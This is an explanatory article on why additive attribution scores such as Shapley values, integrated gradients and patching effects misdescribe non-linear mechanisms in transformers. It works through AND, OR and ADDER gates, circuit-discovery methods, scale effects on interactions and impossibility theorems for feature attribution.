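# Non-linear mechanisms and the failure of additive attribution: why recovering part of the right basis can still give wrong behaviour

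## What additive attribution claims about a network

Additive attribution is a way of explaining a neural network's output by giving each part of the network one number, the part's contribution to that output. It treats the contribution of a set of parts as the sum of their numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, use it to decide which parts matter for a behaviour and by how much. The result is usually a ranking or a list of percentages.

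Additive attribution assumes that the separate effects of a network's parts sum to their combined effect. This assumption can fail because a trained network is a long chain of functions, many of them non-linear, so two parts can have an effect together that neither has alone.

### Components, output and baseline

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then brings a weighted sum of the information at those positions to the current one. An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's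 entries and applies an activation function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

Heads and MLP layers add to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and builds its account of transformers on it. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper also shows that the heads of one layer, which textbooks usually stack into a single matrix multiplication, can be rewritten as separate terms that add. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

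"Component" here means any part of the network that someone might score: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations (the network's internal vectors). Many current studies take their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features.

Computing a score also requires a single number to explain. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a standard test sentence, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk ...". The right continuation is "Mary", and the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", called the logit difference. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives two reasons this measure is convenient. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, so the total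 cancels and the logit difference equals the difference in log-probability. The logit difference is also a projection of the residual stream onto one fixed direction, so it is linear in the stream, ignoring normalisation for now.

The last ingredient is the baseline, the value that replaces a component when it is removed from the vector sum, even if that value is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda list the common choices as zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. They prefer a different prompt because it isolates one property. For example, comparing a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads with one about Joe Biden gives high scores to components that treat the two people differently, and a score of zero to a component that only registers "the answer is a country". That component might score highly under a baseline of zeros. Both scores are valid,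 but they measure different effects.

### Five scores and a case where they agree

N is the set of all n components, and v(S) is the output when the components in S run normally on whatever input reaches them and every other component is set to its baseline. Then v(N) is the ordinary output and v(∅) is the baseline output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of explanation methods as different ways of summarizing v with one number per component. Five scores matter here.

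- Direct logit attribution is cᵢ · (u_Mary − u_John), where cᵢ is the vector that component i adds to the stream at the final position and u_w is the unembedding vector of word w. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the general form. It needs only one ordinary run of the model.
- The removal effect is v(N) − v(N∖{i}): set component i to baseline and leave the rest intact.
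- The solo effect is v({i}) − v(∅): restore component i and leave the rest at baseline.
- The Shapley value is φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i. In words: restore the components one at a time in random order, note how much the output moves when i's turn comes, and average over all orders. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players.
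- Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for a network's inputs, is (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. Here F is the output as a function of the parts' values, x the actual values and x′ the baseline. All the parts move together in a straight line from baseline to actual value, and each collects the output's sensitivity to it along the way.

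Suppose the output is y = 2a + 3b, with a = 4, b = 2 and a baseline of zero for both, so y = 14. The direct attributions are the two terms of the sum, 8 for a and 6 for b. Removing a lowers the output by 8, and removing b lowers it by 6. Restoring only a gives 8, and restoring only b gives 6. The Shapley value of a is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Both are 8, so the average is 8. The gradient with respect to a is 2 everywhere, so integrated gradients gives 4 × 2 = 8 for a, and the same calculation gives 6 for b.

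When the output is linear and the methods share a baseline, the choice of method is therefore a matter of convenience. The scores of any set of components sum to the set's joint effect, so picking the k components with the highest scores gives the set of k with the largest joint effect, without searching through combinations.

Even here the baseline does real work. Move it to a = 3, b = 0 and the scores become 2 for a and 6 for b, which reverses the ranking although the function has not changed. (Direct attribution has zero built in and still returns 8 and 6.)

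Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. On a linear classifier, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input were identical. On a small non-linear classifier, the rank correlations between the methods fell to between 0.42 and 0.80. GPT-2 itself is non-linear, however, even when the classifier is linear. When Xie and Al-Moubayed increased features one at a time inside GPT-2, the size of the resulting change in its logit difference correlated at only 0.26 with the scores from the linear classifier.

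### Two meanings of "additive"

The word "additive" covers two claims, and a good deal of confusion comes from proving one and using the other.

The weaker claim is that the scores sum to the total: Σφᵢ = v(N) − v(∅). This is completeness of scores, which game theorists call efficiency. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use it as one of the two defining properties of the methods they study. Shapley values satisfy it for every function v, and integrated gradients satisfies it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere.

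The stronger claim is that the scores predict the value of every subset S, so that v(S) − v(∅) equals the sum of φᵢ over the members of S. *Explaining by Removing* uses a quantity from game theory called the excess of a set, which is the set's value minus the summed scores of its members. If v(∅) is zero, completeness requires the excess to be zero only for the full set, while the stronger claim requires it to be zero for every set. For ten components, that means 1,023 equations instead of one.

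A scoring method can guarantee completeness by construction, but no method can guarantee the stronger claim, because whether it holds depends on the network. Setting S = {i} in the equation shows that the claim can be true only if each component's score equals its solo effect. The claim also requires each component's removal effect to equal its solo effect, so a difference between the two proves that components interact. Equality doesn't rule out interactions, because with three or more components, interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

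The minimum of two numbers, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, separates the two claims. When the inputs go from a baseline of zero to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley values are one half each. Both attributions are complete, meaning they sum to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. But restoring either input alone leaves the output at 0, and removing either one lowers it from 1 to 0. Neither experiment changes the output by one half, the Shapley value of each input.

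*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) explains where the half comes from. Any v splits uniquely into a term for each component alone, a term for each pair, a term for each triple and so on. A component's Shapley value is its own term, plus half of every pair term it belongs to, plus a third of every triple term, and so on. Each interaction is thus divided evenly among the scores of the components involved. The scores total 100% whether the function consists entirely of separate effects or entirely of interactions, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the scores. A component can even score zero while taking part in several interactions, if these have different signs and cancel. A set of percentages that sums to 100 is therefore no evidence for the stronger claim.

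When a function has no interaction terms, Shapley values recover each component's own term exactly, even if that term is non-linear. For example, y = a² + 3b is non-linear, but the effect of any subset of components is still the sum of its members' effects. This additivity fails only when the non-linearity mixes components.

### Why a sum in the stream is not a sum in behaviour

A transformer's residual stream is a sum and the logit difference is a projection of it, so the output seems to be a sum of contributions. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits this way, with one term per head and per MLP layer, and the decomposition is commonly used. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses it to attribute the next token to different stretches of the prompt, and writes the sum "ignoring layer normalization". *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies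 it to a transformer that predicts the rank of elliptic curves, and reports that attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

The sum accurately describes a single run, apart from the normalisation, but it doesn't show what would happen if a component were missing. Later terms are computed from earlier ones, so removing a head in layer 3 changes what every layer from 4 onwards adds. Three operations lie between the residual stream and the rest of the computation, and each can mix contributions.

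Before a layer uses the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the size of each component's contribution depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles. Their sum has length 5, and dividing by that length scales the first contribution to 0.6. If the second component is removed, the first contribution scales to 1, even though the first component's output hasn't changed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this effect at the final normalisation. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared direct logit attribution, which holds the divisor fixed, with the true direct effect, calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and normalising again. The two differed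 by 49% of the average effect size (95% interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, the difference was zero.

That result applies only to the direct route from a head to the output. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of the effect of replacing a component's activation and letting the later layers respond. Removing layer normalisation did not significantly improve this estimate, which suggests that most of the error on the indirect routes comes from the other two operations.

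An attention head computes its weights from products of two projections of the residual stream, a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. It then multiplies the information it moves from each position by that position's weight. The effect of a contribution to one factor therefore depends on what other components have contributed to the other factor.

Contributions that add in the stream may not have additive effects after an activation function. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If two components each contribute 0.6, their sum in the stream is 1.2 and the neuron outputs 0.2, but with either component alone it outputs zero.

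An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up its features. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) point out that this does not guarantee that the features' effects on the model's output add, because the rest of the model still has to process the activation. They prove that the joint effects of features add exactly if everything downstream is affine (linear plus a constant) over the activations tested. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive a matching condition for experiments that replace the activations of heads. They note that when this condition fails, scores measured one component at a time need not predict the combined effect of several.

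Whether the stronger claim holds therefore has to be tested for each network, behaviour, set of components and baseline. Researchers often take it for granted when they sum scores over a group of heads, or keep the top twenty heads and discard the rest.

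## How joint action defeats a single score per component

People call a network non-linear for at least four reasons, which do very different amounts of damage to additive attribution.

### Four things called non-linear

The mildest non-linearity is a curved response to one component, as in y = a² + 3b, where the components' effects still add. An additive model can fit the curve if each component has its own function instead of its own slope. This is called a generalized additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg trained one on census data about travel and computed approximate Shapley values for its outputs. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

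When a component's effect on y is curved, its score is still misleading if read as a rate. Raising a from a baseline of 0 to 4 adds 16 to y, but halving it from 4 to 2 lowers y by 12, not the 8 that a constant rate would predict. The gradient at a = 4 is 8, so multiplying gradient by value gives 32, twice the true effect. A gradient method can therefore be badly wrong even about a component that doesn't interact with any other.

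Interaction is the kind of joint action that no additive model can represent. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines a set of variables as interacting in a function f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the variables. The paper's example is ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU is the activation function that turns negative values into zero. It cannot be written as a function of x₁ alone plus a function of x₂ alone.

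Whether an experiment reveals an interaction also depends on which states it compares. Suppose x₁ goes from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 0 to 3. ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is then 2 after the first change alone, 3 after the second alone, and 5 after both, so the effects are additive. If x₁ goes from 0 to −2 instead, the three outputs are 0, 3 and 1. The first change has no effect alone but lowers the output by 2 once the second has been made. The function is the same in both experiments, so a finding of additivity applies only to the states tested.

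The third kind is a non-linear readout. The components' effects may be additive in the logits and become non-additive only when softmax turns the logits into probabilities, or when a researcher records whether the top answer was right. The joint effect is real in the reported units, but it arises in this last step rather than in the components' own computation.

A network can also store a concept on a curve. Suppose the months sit on a circle in activation space, 30 degrees apart with December at zero, so that the network needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, to represent the month. A later layer can detect any given month with a weighted sum of the two coordinates, and the two directions' contributions to that sum add exactly. But neither direction alone identifies the month; January and November, for example, have the same cosine. Integrated gradients would collect sensitivities along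 a straight line such as the one from January to July, whose midpoint is the centre of the circle and represents no month. A researcher who labels one direction "the month feature" would therefore misdescribe the representation, even though the scores can be correct for the output.

### Splitting an effect into single and joint terms

The set function v makes the idea of a joint effect exact. As before, v(S) is the output when the components in S run normally and the rest sit at baseline. Each component has a term of its own, which is its solo effect:

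m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅)

Each pair has a term for whatever the two solo effects leave unexplained:

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

The general rule adds and subtracts in the same alternating way (inclusion-exclusion), over all subsets L of S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians call the operation that computes it from v the Möbius transform. Summing m(L) over every subset L of S gives back v(S), with m(∅) = v(∅). The stronger of the two claims behind the word "additive", that one score per component predicts the effect of every subset, holds exactly when m(S) = 0 for every S with two or more components.

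The expansion also shows that the removal effect of component i minus its solo effect equals the sum of all joint terms that include i, so a nonzero difference means that i interacts with other components. With two components there is only one joint term, and the difference equals that term.

The full expansion requires measuring the output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n components. Ten components need 1,024 measurements, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small would need about 2 × 10⁴³. Those heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so a common compromise is to fit a model with only single and pair terms.

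Noise makes the higher-order terms even harder to estimate. A term for k components is a signed sum of 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has an independent error of the same size, the term's error is twice that size for a pair and about eleven times that size for seven components. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, built to have a single term of a chosen order. They could estimate a three-way term precisely and reliably detect a seven-way term, but estimating the seven-way term's size precisely took prohibitively many samples. With too few samples, the estimates showed lower-order effects that the function doesn't have.

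Even a single pair is expensive to test thoroughly, because two components may interact only when the others are in a particular state, and the others have 2ⁿ⁻² states. Tsang and colleagues save effort by testing each pair in two of them: all other features at their actual values, and all at baseline. They assume that interactions among more than three features don't depend on a mixture of actual and baseline values. That seems reasonable for words and blanks in a sentence, which is the case they argue from. It is less safe for a network with spare parts. Suppose the output requires component D and any one of A, B and C. A and B are substitutes, but with C running they are both superfluous, and with D at baseline nothing works, so neither test shows the interaction between them. It appears only with C off and D on. (Tsang and colleagues would still put the four in one group, because they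 merge overlapping pairs and each of A, B and C visibly interacts with D.)

### Four ways to join two components

Two components are enough to show how much a single score can leave out. Let A and B each be either running or at baseline, and consider four functions that output 0 when both are at baseline. ADDER sums the two contributions, scaled so that the total is 1 when both are running. AND outputs 1 only when both are running, OR when at least one is, and XOR (exclusive or) when exactly one is.

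| Gate | Output with A only | B only | Both | Pair term | Solo effect (A, B) | Removal effect (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Judged only by their solo effects, the two inputs to an AND appear to do nothing. OR and XOR can't be told apart this way, and adding the solo effects gives an expected joint effect of 2 for both.

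Scoring components only by the effect of removing each one makes both halves of an OR look useless. It also makes each half of an AND seem responsible for the entire output, so their shares add up to 200%.

The Shapley value avoids both problems because its scores always add up to the total, but it gives three different mechanisms the same pair of scores. Someone who sees ½ and ½ cannot tell whether disabling A will halve the output, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged. For XOR, both scores are zero because the output is the same with both components running as with neither, which leaves no total to divide, yet switching either component on or off always changes the output by 1.

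Such errors matter most when researchers use scores to choose which components to keep. Suppose A and B form an OR, so the output gains 10 if either is present, and C independently adds 1. Removing A, B or C alone lowers the output by 0, 0 or 1 respectively, so a researcher who keeps only the top scorer keeps C and loses 10 of the 11 units. If A and B instead form an AND, so the output gains 10 only when both are present, adding each component alone gives the same scores and leads to the same mistake.

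For two components, though not for larger groups, the solo and removal effects together are enough to identify the gate.

The gates are still easy to understand. An OR of ten components takes one line to describe, yet its expansion has 1,023 terms, each +1 or −1, while an AND of ten has a single term. This difference arises because the expansion starts with every component at baseline and adds components. If it starts with everything running and removes components, OR has the single term and AND has 1,023. Bordt and von Luxburg make a related point about a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by looking at the most similar known cases. Its expansion contained a great deal of interaction, though the method is easy to follow. A large number of joint terms is therefore evidence against additive scores, but not evidence that no short explanation exists.

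### Is interaction only a matter of scale?

Psychologists and statisticians have long known that interactions can appear or disappear depending on the units of measurement. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. The joint effects that researchers find in networks may likewise be additive effects measured in the wrong units.

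Some interactions between components appear only because of the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" starts at −4, and two components each add 3. Counting only those two names, the probability of "Mary" starts at 0.02. Either component alone raises it by 0.25, but the two together raise it by 0.86, far more than the 0.50 expected if their effects added. There is no interaction in logits, where the two together add 6.

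Whether two components resemble an AND gate or an OR gate can depend on the starting point. From −6, either component alone raises the probability by 0.04, while removing either one from the pair lowers it by 0.45, so they resemble an AND gate. From 0, the two figures swap, and the same components resemble an OR gate. From −3, both figures are 0.45, and the effects happen to add in probability too.

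Accuracy is worse, because it has a hard threshold. Suppose the logit difference starts at −4 and each component adds 3. Either component alone raises it to −1, so the answer is still wrong, and it becomes right only when both together raise it to 2. An experimenter who records only whether the answer is right would see the two components act as a perfect AND, even though their effects on the logit difference simply add.

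Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference largely because probability is a non-linear function of the logits. An extra 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Their example patches GPT-2 Medium one layer at a time on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability jumps. The rank of the correct answer jumps around layer 15 and shows no other effect.

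Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out how far this objection goes for experiments on memory. A psychologist measures the probability of recall but cares about the quality of the stored information, and usually knows only that one rises with the other. Loftus took a single set of hypothetical results and drew four possible curves linking quality to recall. Under two of them the interaction was still present in the quality of the stored information, under the third it vanished and under the fourth it reversed. Only a crossover interaction, in which the order of the results for one factor depends on the level of the other, is certain to remain whichever curve is correct.

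In a network, a crossover means that restoring A raises the output when B is at baseline and lowers it when B is running. A strictly increasing change of units preserves order, so it cannot remove a crossover, whether in XOR or any other function. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) cites a medical example from a large British study. Women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had never used it, while among obese women the ratio was 0.67. No such change to the risk scale makes the therapy's effect the same in both groups.

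Loftus also counts results that merely touch as crossovers, which includes exact AND and OR gates. In an AND, restoring A has an effect when B is running and none when it isn't. No strictly increasing function can turn a zero difference into a positive one, so rescaling the output can't remove the interaction. But this argument requires a difference of exactly zero, and measured effects in a real network are rarely exactly zero. If each half of the AND does even a little alone, giving outputs of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 1, some increasing function maps these to 0, ½, ½ and 1, which removes the interaction. The argument also fails for a perfect AND measured in accuracy, because accuracy depends on a threshold, which is not strictly increasing, and the logits beneath it could still add.

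The objection is strong for a single pair, but weaker when one scale has to serve a whole network. Suppose a second pair has outputs of 0, 0.99, 0.99 and 1. A scale that makes this pair additive must put 0.99 halfway between 0 and 1, but the first pair requires a scale that puts 0.01 there. No increasing function can do both. So if a network contains both a near-AND and a near-OR over the same range of outputs, no single choice of units can remove both interactions.

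Geneticists have tested whether the effects of genes combine additively. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large health database. It found 188 cases in which the effect of a polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects, differed significantly between the sexes. Taking logarithms of the trait removed 23% of these interactions, and some power transformation removed 46%. The interaction for height was highly significant in centimetres but not significant in log-centimetres, because the genetic effects multiply instead of adding. The interaction for testosterone largely remained under every transformation tested. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* (Sailer and Harms, 2017) estimated the scale from the data in seven experiments on combinations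 of mutations. Five had a non-linear scale, but significant interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven after correction. The proportions in these studies are not evidence about transformers, but the studies do show that correcting the scale can be worthwhile and still leave a good deal of interaction.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the psychologists Loftus discussed, because they know that softmax produces the final probabilities. They can undo it by working in logits. An interaction that remains in the logits did not come from softmax, but may have come from attention, an activation function or layer normalisation.

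An interaction can also matter even if a change of units would remove it. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Adding the separate effects predicts 30.9, and multiplying them predicts 221.3. The joint effect is somewhat more than additive (though not significantly so) and much less than multiplicative. Which comparison matters depends on the purpose. The study aimed to decide whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on the number of extra cases. Similarly, logits are the better units for working out a mechanism, but users encounter probabilities and chosen words, so anyone who reports shares of a probability has to account for the interactions in probability.

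### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 Small

The gates also determine what an automated search will find. Researchers often look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Most use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt and insert values from a corrupted one to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert clean values to see what restores it. For two components side by side, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, noising measures each component's removal effect and denoising measures its solo effect.

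Heimersheim and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that patching one component at a time can miss components that act jointly. If C = A AND B, denoising A alone does not restore C because B is still corrupted, and the same holds for denoising B alone. Denoising therefore misses both inputs, while noising detects them. If C = A OR B, noising A alone does not change C because B is still clean, so noising misses both inputs and denoising detects them. They suggested that AND structures could arise where a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where a backup head can take over.

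*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another. It builds on this observation to classify the edges that arrive at each receiver as AND, OR or ADDER. Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all those of OR and ADDER gates.

Under noising, the number of an OR gate's two input edges that a search keeps depends on the search method. ACDC, a greedy search, tests edges one at a time and permanently deletes those that seem not to matter. It deletes the first of the two edges it tests and keeps the second, which the gate now needs, so the order of testing determines which edge survives. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all the edges at once, also keeps one, because the circuit needs one to work and the penalty on size discourages a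 second. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the other edges intact, and finds neither.

Chen and colleagues checked this in a toy transformer with two heads, each with a constant output of 1. Applying the activation function ReLU(x − 1) to their sum, x, gives an AND, and applying 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR. The three methods behaved as predicted. The gradient method fails on the OR because x is 2 when both heads are running, and the OR function is flat there.

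Researchers judge a circuit partly by its faithfulness, how closely it reproduces the model's output when run in place of the model. They also want completeness, which for a circuit means that it includes everything that matters to the behaviour. (This has nothing to do with scores summing to a total.) Chen and colleagues test completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and measuring how badly the model then does the task. They derive the smallest set of edges that achieves the best result on each test:

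| Test | AND edges needed | OR edges needed | ADDER edges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | all | one per gate | all |
| Completeness | one per gate | all | all |

A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard backups. The completeness test can also miss an omitted component. Deleting one input of an AND is enough to disable it, so a circuit that includes only one of the two inputs can get a perfect result, even though the behaviour depends on both.

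To remedy this, Chen and colleagues run noising and denoising together and, for ACDC and EAP, add the two effects for each edge. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, those that only denoising finds are OR edges, and those that both find are ADDER edges. The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit is much smaller, many ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, many are mislabelled as OR. Chen and colleagues use circuits of equal size, which keeps the mislabelling acceptably low by their measure.

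The labels were tested by deleting one or two edges from the same receiver in GPT-2 Small as it completed the sentence about John and Mary. For AND gates, deleting two edges did about as much damage as deleting one. For OR gates, deleting one did little. For ADDER gates, deleting two did much more damage than deleting one. The two-edge results for AND and ADDER are stronger evidence than the single deletions, which largely repeat the test that assigned the labels.

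Two weaknesses remain. First, the damage is a change in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and for small changes it grows with the square of the shift in logits. Two equal shifts that add in logits therefore produce about four times the divergence of one, so an additive pair can look partly redundant under noising. Second, the rule would label XOR edges ADDER, because switching either input changes the output from both starting points, so noising and denoising would both find the edges. Deleting both edges at once would reveal the error, since the output would return to its original value.

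Chen and colleagues then compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by the combined method. They used the names task and two others, one about comparing years and one about grammatical agreement, and the circuits ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, deleting the combined circuit damaged the model more than deleting the noising circuit, and the gap was widest for EAP, which finds no OR edges under noising. The combined circuits were also more repeatable. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For Edge Pruning at 5,000 edges on the names task, the noising circuits disagreed on about 510 more edges, on average, than the combined ones. The difference was 127 for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. This fits the theory, because under noising Edge Pruning and ACDC keep an arbitrary member of each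 OR gate, while EAP keeps none.

The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits and more faithful than the denoising ones, except that with EAP they clearly beat the noising circuits too. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better, and they call their contribution largely theoretical. The near-tie follows from their derivation. A circuit can omit every spare edge of every OR gate without becoming less faithful, so a high faithfulness score is no evidence that the circuit includes these backups.

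Chen and colleagues found that the sorted edges fit the roles that earlier work had assigned to heads in the names task. AND gates mostly joined heads with different jobs. For example, an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, needed input both from heads that detect a duplicated word and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same job, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, as one would expect of backups. ADDER gates drew more on MLP layers and tended to span the greatest distance in the network.

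In later work, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same three gates and the same rule for separating them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead looks for backups by disabling a chosen set of primary components and then searching for whatever compensates.

How common each gate is depends on the method. Under ACDC, which keeps every edge above a threshold, AND, OR and ADDER edges were nearly equal in number, so roughly two thirds of the edges belonged to AND or OR gates, where no single score describes an edge's effect. EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges, and Edge Pruning also found few AND edges, leaving ADDER edges in a clear majority. ADDER gates also had the largest effects on the output, while AND and OR gates had much smaller effects of about equal size.

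EAP and Edge Pruning favour edges with large individual effects, but an AND or OR gate has to spread its effect over several edges. These methods therefore tend to return circuits in which most effects are additive, whatever the network is like. Such a circuit does not show that the network itself is mostly additive with a few gates.

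## What the impossibility theorems prove and what they leave open

The gates show that additive scores can mislead in particular networks. Impossibility theorems prove more generally that, for some questions, no scoring method of a certain kind can be reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved one that covers both Shapley values and integrated gradients. It concerns a network's input features and questions such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. It also applies inside a network if we treat a layer's activations as the inputs to the layers above it, provided the premises still hold.

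### Four premises and a coin

Each of these questions is about what the output does as one feature moves within a window around its actual value, for example by up to 10% of its range either way. The theorem has four premises:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
- **Linearity, in a restricted sense:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
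- **A distant baseline:** at least some of the baseline values lie outside the window.
- **A rich class of models:** the model could be any function that behaves in the specified way inside the window and consists of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly if the behaviour inside the window is also made of straight pieces.

Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature inside the window. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "falls" for the model whose output falls and on which it does worst. Its specificity is its chance of answering "rises" for the model whose output rises and on which it does worst. By the theorem, specificity cannot exceed 1 minus sensitivity. A coin that lands on "falls" 70% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity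 of 0.3, so no rule based on the scores can have a higher specificity at the same sensitivity. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as flat and rising.

### One score, opposite behaviours

The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single feature. Completeness makes that feature's score equal to the output at its actual value minus the output at baseline, regardless of how the output varies between those two points.

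Let the feature's actual value be 1, the baseline 0 and the window 0.9 to 1.1. Model A is f(t) = t. Model B is f(t) = 2 − t inside the window, and below it rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1.1 at t = 0.9. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from its actual value raises A's output and lowers B's.

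The score can also change while the behaviour stays the same. If Model A started at 6 and fell to 0.9 at the edge of the window, the feature's score would be 1 − 6 = −5, although nothing inside the window would change. One can pair any behaviour with any score by choosing the slope outside the window. For several features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up such one-feature functions, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps the score from its own function.

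The models in the proof therefore contain no interactions. When the baseline is a single point, their scores correctly predict the effect of moving any set of features to baseline, which is the stronger of the two meanings of "additive". The scores fail only when a feature moves to a value other than its current one or its baseline, because the model's response to that feature is non-linear. So the theorem is a reason not to read a score as the effect of slightly increasing or decreasing a component, but it is no evidence that scores mispredict the effect of removing components.

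One of the paper's examples doesn't quite fit the theorem, which applies only to features that can take more than a few values. Liu and colleagues (2021) studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A criterion is either kept or dropped, so it has only two values. The inference is still unsafe, because interactions can cancel in a Shapley value.

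### Are trained networks simpler than the theorem allows?

The theorem is about worst cases, and training may rarely produce models that are non-linear in the places those cases require. If the model is linear, for example, Shapley values and integrated gradients give correct answers to all these questions.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first calculates how often the scores fail on average in a very simple class, the functions axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the sign of a complete and linear score at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. However, their proof also assumes that the baseline values average zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. If the baseline is instead a single value of 0.9 and n = 2, the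 signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because the baseline is so close to x = 1.

Their second reply is an experiment in which they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether higher or lower values gave the larger average output, and whether the output varied unusually widely. They then tried to predict both results from the scores, using 40 thresholds.

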